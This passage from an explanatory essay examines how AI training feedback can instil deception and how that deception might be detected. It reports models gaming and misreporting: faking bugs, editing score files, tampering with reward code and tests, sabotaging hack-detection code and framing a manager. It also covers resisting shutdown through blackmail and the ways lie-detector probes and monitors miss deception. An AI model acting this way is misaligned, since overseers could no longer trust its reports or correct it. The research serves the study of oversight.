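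Lower monitorability makes some of the encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of serious misbehaviour by both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often, but if it caught only 45% of Astra's, the two misbehaved about equally often. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, particularly if the monitor could also see what the models did, but the number of flags cannot rule it out.

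Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before it writes a word. Safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. About forty researchers had already called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity in a July 2025 paper (TNW, 2026).

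### Lie detectors that read activations

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, usually from one layer, to estimate whether the model's output is a lie. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, most of which come from models that were following instructions. For instance, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. Lies told on instruction arise quite differently from bluffs that training reinforced because raters scored them highly.

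Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether detectors trained on instructed lies also catch lies that training has instilled. On instructed lies, detection improved with the capability of the model under test, across 31 models. They then trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, treated the user as a woman when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues kept only denials that the model's written reasoning contradicted. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

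| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

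They also question whether many models built for such tests lie at all. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and it may have learned the words as a reflex. In seven families of models trained to deceive, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. This problem also affects the study of functional deception, because a reinforced bluff could be a reflex that leaves no contradiction for a probe to find. The shopping assistants trained by Liang and colleagues are a more hopeful case, since their beliefs about the products changed little when their claims did.

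Probes can also respond to something that often accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets. They then measured how often a probe rated a correct answer in round brackets as more truthful than a wrong answer in square ones, where 0.5 is chance. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 and most below 0.2, so they usually rated the false answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The exception tended to give reversed scores elsewhere.

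A probe for detecting lies could be seriously unreliable on bluffs that training has reinforced. Chat models are trained to be honest, so their lies tend to be unlikely replies and contrary to their training, and a probe can learn to use either cue. When feedback rewards bluffing, a bluff becomes the likely reply and is consistent with the model's training. A probe that depends on those cues may therefore get worse at recognising bluffs as they become more common.

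Von Klinski and colleagues improved the training examples by adding questions on which the prompt required the wrong answer, so that following the prompt no longer meant telling the truth. Their new probe scored a perfect 1 on the brackets test. It scored 0.98 when the model played characters such as a flat-earther and gave both true and false answers under the same role-play prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.33 in that condition. The new probe compares a statement with what the model says by default, whatever its reason for saying otherwise, so it suits functional deception better than a probe that looks for intent. But von Klinski and colleagues designed it with these confounding cues in mind and expect that others remain. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on types of lie they were not trained on, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the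 lie. Even a perfect truth detector would miss paltering, which misleads with true statements.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector with impressive accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are deceptive, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive outputs and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 189 alarms, or about 48%, are right. The result depends heavily on how common deception is:

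| Share of outputs that are deceptive | Deceptive outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 60 | 98% |

The bottom row matches the running example, in which the model bluffs on 40% of tasks. Alarms are therefore least trustworthy when deception is rare, which is also when a developer would most like to stop it.

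By counting alarms, a developer can judge the model as a whole more reliably than any single output. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest model would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 outputs, give or take 10 by chance, so 189 alarms would be strong evidence that something was wrong, even though no single alarm could be trusted. This works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate for the kind of text in question. If the detector flags 1.9% of honest outputs, an honest model would also set off about 190 alarms.

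A probe's measured error rates are easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. If 1% of replies were deceptive, the correction would lower the share of alarms that were correct only from about 49% to 43%, but the probe would miss 27 in 100 deceptive replies instead of 4.

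A second check on the flagged outputs helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 deceptive outputs and only about one of the 99 honest ones, so roughly 99% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two checks that tend to make the same mistakes would do much worse. The critique of the Opus 4.8 system card raises this concern because the evaluators came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8 and might have agreed because they shared assumptions.

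### Words the model has not written

Researchers can also look for concepts in a model's activations without training a detector for lies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. The lens can then be applied to the activations at one point in a text to give a ranked list of words, many of which the model never writes.

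They used the lens on transcripts from Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted a fake one to present as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model wrote any word suggesting deception. In another, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. In both cases, as in the running example, a model passes off failed work as success, and the lens results suggest that its internals can reflect the falsehood.

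The lens also picked up an aim that researchers had planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this. They used the model to test whether auditing teams with different levels of access could discover the objective. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was an ordinary multiplication problem, while neither word appeared for a comparison model. But they knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more common words such as "chat" and "assistant".

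A suspicious word also doesn't show that feedback taught the model to deceive. In a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared at the start of replies to innocent requests. But these words had already appeared after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating.

Well-practised deception might not show up in the lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that the patterns the lens can read make up less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Claude has had enormous practice at continuing text. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass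 these patterns in the same way.

Reinforcement is a form of practice, so the lens might reveal a new bluff more readily than an established one. The evidence so far is mixed, because reinforcement learning made the suspicious words more frequent in the model that cheated on programming tasks. Researchers could test this by applying the lens to successive checkpoints as bluffing spreads and checking whether words such as "fake" eventually become less frequent.

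### Running the same situation again

Developers can also change what a model's activations represent and see whether its behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

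In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. But an auditor who observed only the ordinary runs would have seen no blackmail. Blackmail is not deception, but a model might also bluff less when it recognises a test.

A simpler experiment could reveal functional deception without reading activations. A developer could give the booking assistant the same 100 failed bookings twice, once with the error visible to the user and once with it hidden. If the assistant admits 95 failures when the user can see the error but only 60 when the user cannot, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the assistant's honesty depends on what the user can check. Repeating the comparison on a checkpoint saved before training on user ratings would show whether that training caused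 the difference. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a firefly, so Floreano and colleagues had to evolve colonies of robots to make comparisons of this kind. However, the experiment covers only situations the developer thinks to try.

### Inspection as audit and inspection as reward

All of these methods are most informative when their results do not affect training. If a developer uses a probe only for audits, the probe's results do not reinforce the deceptions it misses. If the probe's score becomes part of the reward, the probe is another imperfect evaluator, and the first premise applies to it as it does to a human rater. Training a model against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion (Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, 2025).

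Using a detector in this way also makes its later results harder to interpret. Suppose a model produces 100 deceptive outputs, the detector flags 90 of them, and further training removes exactly those 90. The detector now flags nothing, although 10 deceptive outputs remain. It would also flag nothing if training had made the model completely honest. To distinguish the two cases, the developer needs evidence from a source that was not used in training.

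A company that intends to keep inspection separate from reward can still mix them by accident. According to an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI has a policy of not penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the chain of thought remains useful for monitoring. But it found that some graders had received the chain of thought while scoring attempts, and that this had affected released models. OpenAI corrected the reward process and reported no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

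An audit can also select for undetected deception even if its results aren't used in any reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of them deceptive, and an audit has an independent 10% chance of missing the deception in each. The chance that at least one version passes is then 88%. A developer who releases a version that passed should therefore disclose how many failed.

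## Whether rewarded deception spreads to other situations

An audit covers only some of the situations a model will encounter after release, so the audit's value depends on how widely learned deception spreads. A booking assistant that has learned to hide failed bookings might be honest about everything else, or it might also invent test results and conceal mistakes in spreadsheets. The fifth premise of the inference is that the deception continues outside the cases where the evaluator rewarded it.

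### Narrow and flexible deception in animals and people

Predatory female fireflies deceive males of several species, but always with a false reply to a mating signal. According to *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, most of the males whose flashes they answer belong to the genus *Photinus*. Besides a meal, a *Photuris* female gets defensive steroids that she cannot make herself, which protect her and her eggs from predators. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* reports that nobody has seen males of the predatory species hunt other fireflies, although they share nearly all their genes with the females. Selection for luring prey would make a firefly deceptive in other ways only if the genes involved also affected those other behaviours.

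Primates can deceive more flexibly. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee who heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him and rearranged his lips to remove his fear grin before turning round. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten call this tactical deception, in which an animal uses an act from its normal repertoire in a way likely to mislead another.

*Catch me if you can* describes Robert Mitchell's four levels of deception: fixed appearance, fixed responses to a trigger, behaviour learned through reward, and acts intended to deceive. The firefly's reply fits the second level, and a bluff reinforced by training most resembles the third. Deception can be flexible without reaching the fourth level. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal can learn how others respond in different circumstances without understanding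 what they believe.

Deception can also occur in many situations without spreading from one to another. The mathematical model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* predicts that species that cooperate in more ways will deceive more, because each form of cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit. (The prediction depends on deception working less well as it becomes common.) Similarly, if raters prefer confident answers on every subject, training will reward bluffing on every subject. The fifth premise matters most when the evaluator makes errors on only a few kinds of task.

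People may be honest in one role and dishonest in another. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this in 2014 with 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. According to a summary from the University of Zurich, they asked some of the bankers about their jobs and the others about their leisure. The bankers then tossed a coin in private and could earn up to $200 by misreporting the results. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. If a group reports winning 60%, and nobody misreports a win as a loss, its members have misreported roughly a fifth of their losses.

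Bankers who had talked about leisure were honest on average, while those who had answered questions about work were significantly less honest. The same questions had no such effect on 133 people from other industries.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 1,282 people in the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and Europe. Among the 768 bankers, they found no significant difference between the two groups. However, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), only two of the 27 institutions the researchers approached took part, both commercial banks. Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture agreed. The replication therefore leaves open whether some banks have a culture that encourages lying, but it is a good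 reason not to assume that most do.

### How an update for one task changes others

A language model uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so training on one can change its behaviour on another. In a simplified version, the model represents each situation as a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1 (a unit vector), and the log-odds of bluffing are a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights adjusted by training. A gradient step that encourages bluffing in situation A adds a multiple of A's vector to the weights. If this raises the log-odds in A by some amount, it changes the log-odds in situation B by that amount times the dot product of the two vectors. The dot product is 1 if the model represents the situations identically and 0 if their representations have nothing in common.

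Suppose that bluffing starts at 1% in both situations and that training raises it to 90% in A, an increase of 6.8 in log-odds. With no training on B at all, bluffing there becomes:

| Overlap between A and B | Bluffing in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 70% |

Honesty spreads in the same way. If the evaluator rewards the model for admitting failure in A, the model also becomes more honest in B. Developers usually train on a mixture of tasks, so how the model behaves in a new situation depends partly on which rewarded situation the new one most resembles.

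If the evaluator rewards bluffs in A and honesty in B, a model trained on both situations can learn both behaviours rather than a compromise between them. For any overlap in the table, some set of weights gives 90% bluffing in A and 1% in B. The model may then also deceive in a third situation that resembles A.

Real networks are far more complicated, but there is evidence of a similar overlap in them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after narrow training in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). The activations changed in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and on separate test questions. Misbehaviour spread broadly but unevenly, and activations from before the training helped predict the model's later scores on particular questions.

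In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues identified a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". It was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Pushing the original model's activations in that direction produced malicious answers, and pushing the misaligned models' activations the other way suppressed such answers. Training may therefore make a dishonest answer more likely by strengthening a character that the model learned in pretraining, which would affect many tasks.

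### Training on deceptive examples

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named this kind of spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, most of them unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, for instance, and gave dangerous medical advice. In other tests, it also lied about facts.

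In the experiment, a control model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Apparently, neither did a second control model, trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second model learned to write much the same code as the misaligned model, but without hiding anything from the user, so concealment seemed to matter more than the security flaws.

Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. All these experiments supplied the bad answers directly, so they show that a narrow deception can spread once a model has learned it, but not that a model would learn it from an evaluator's mistakes.

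Broad misalignment can also stay hidden until a prompt contains cues from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to normally worded questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when asked to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

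They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up a fifth of the recipes, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. This resembles the claim about bankers reminded of their jobs, but the same model can answer both versions of a question many times.

The effect makes it hard to tell whether corrective training has worked. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 harmless examples and still found misaligned answers to prompts with cues from programming. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples, Betley's second control, gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training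 prompts, so permission had limited where the misalignment appeared but had not prevented it.

### When researchers describe the hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by using programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. They told the model how to cheat on these tasks, either in the prompt or through earlier training on synthetic documents (invented articles and similar texts). The evaluator rewarded programs that passed the tests, including those that passed by cheating.

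As the model learned to reward hack, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the developers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in about 12% of trials.

Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment on other tests by 75–90%, although the model still hacked nearly all the time. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The evaluator rewarded the same actions either way, so the rewards alone did not determine how much misalignment spread.

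*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that such a prompt brings what the model would already do closer to what training rewards, so training changes the model less. A hack that the prompt permits also no longer deceives whoever wrote the prompt. Ordinary feedback seldom includes such permission. For example, a user who praises a false booking confirmation has not told the assistant that lying is acceptable. The results without a permissive prompt are therefore the closer comparison for the fifth premise.

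Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail, and described two hacks in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to hack, its average score across ten measures of misalignment rose. One of these measured unprompted deception of users. The average did not rise in models trained with the loopholes closed. Inoculation prompting brought the scores of hacking models close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

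They then tried to give the model the same permission through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents or a permissive prompt. So a model's stated view of a behaviour can be a poor guide to what else it will learn when training rewards that behaviour.

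Other replications have been less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. One test bears directly on deception. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the use of AI if one more human manager breaks the rules, so it could benefit by inventing a violation. The table gives results for some of the more misaligned runs:

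| Model and source of the hacks | Average misalignment | Framed the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

A model that had learned to fool programming tests could also invent evidence against a colleague, but how often it did so varied greatly, even between two runs of the same model. Training with the hacks disabled also made Olmo 7B slightly more misaligned, so hacking cannot account for its whole misalignment score. The documents about hacking raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so some of the apparent spread may come from those documents and not from rewards.

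Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. Misalignment was highest with such prompts on two tests, including the one about the manager. But *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three smaller models. Dubiński and colleagues found that even when the technique works on ordinary questions, prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could bring out misalignment, including prompts with the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker but still present when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning.

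Models also differ in how readily learning one hack leads to others. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on one set of hacks and tested them on another. Qwen models became better at the new hacks only when prompted to hack, whereas GPT-OSS models improved even without such a prompt.

### What has spread from feedback alone

The inference is about deception that feedback produces, so the most relevant experiments are those in which nobody shows the model deceptive examples or describes the hack. There are fewer of these experiments, and their results are weaker.

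*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Carson Denison and colleagues (2024), was an early study of whether rewarding deception in some situations makes it spread to others. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that it could game, starting with flattering a user's political views and ending with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, a situation it had not seen in training. It rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed this. A model that had not been trained on the sequence never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

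The difference is too large to be chance, but the trained model tampered only about once in 730 trials. The researchers also chose a sequence of tasks that led towards tampering and made the code easy to access. Training the model not to game the early tasks reduced later tampering but did not eliminate it, which suggests that honesty also spreads only partly to other situations.

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning in four subjects. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. The models received only scores, not examples of bad answers. Those rewarded for inaccuracy became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy". The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. Because a score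 carries little information, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already present in the model.

This shows that misalignment can spread from feedback alone. But the grader generally preferred wrong answers, whereas an imperfect evaluator usually prefers right ones. In the running example, 54 of the bluffing model's 66 approvals go to tasks it solved. Those approvals might help sustain an honest character while the other 12 encourage bluffing. The experiment did not include such a mixture.

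In a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues report that reward hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. That increase matters more for the fifth premise than whether a model praises Nazis, because a model can deceive people about its work in many situations without becoming malicious in conversation.

Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, have since learned to hack various programming tasks without anyone describing the hacks to them. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models then hacked more often on some unfamiliar tasks, especially programming tasks, but hardly at all on others. Their scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

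The training may have been too short to produce a broader change, and the tests measure serious misconduct, so they could miss a small rise in everyday bluffing. The experiments with fallible raters also began with feedback alone, but they mainly measured deception in settings like those used in training. One of their models learned to mislead a small minority of users while treating the others properly, which is evidence that feedback can produce narrow deception. On present evidence, deception learned from feedback alone can spread to similar work, but its spread to unrelated situations depends heavily on the model and the training.

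A more direct test of whether rewarded deception spreads would train a booking assistant on user ratings that favour false confirmations, then ask it to repair a spreadsheet that cannot be repaired. The control would be a second copy trained on the same bookings with ratings that favour honest error reports. If the first copy claimed to have repaired the spreadsheet more often than the second, deception would have spread from the first copy's training, honesty from the second's, or both. A third copy with no training on bookings would help to tell which.

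A model's focus on its grader might also carry over from one task to another. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. But many of them had impossible tasks, and they influenced one another through a shared message board, so they are not 700 independent observations. There was also no comparison group of agents trained differently. To find out whether rewards caused the focus on the scorer, researchers would have to put models trained on different rewards into the same situation, with and without the message board.
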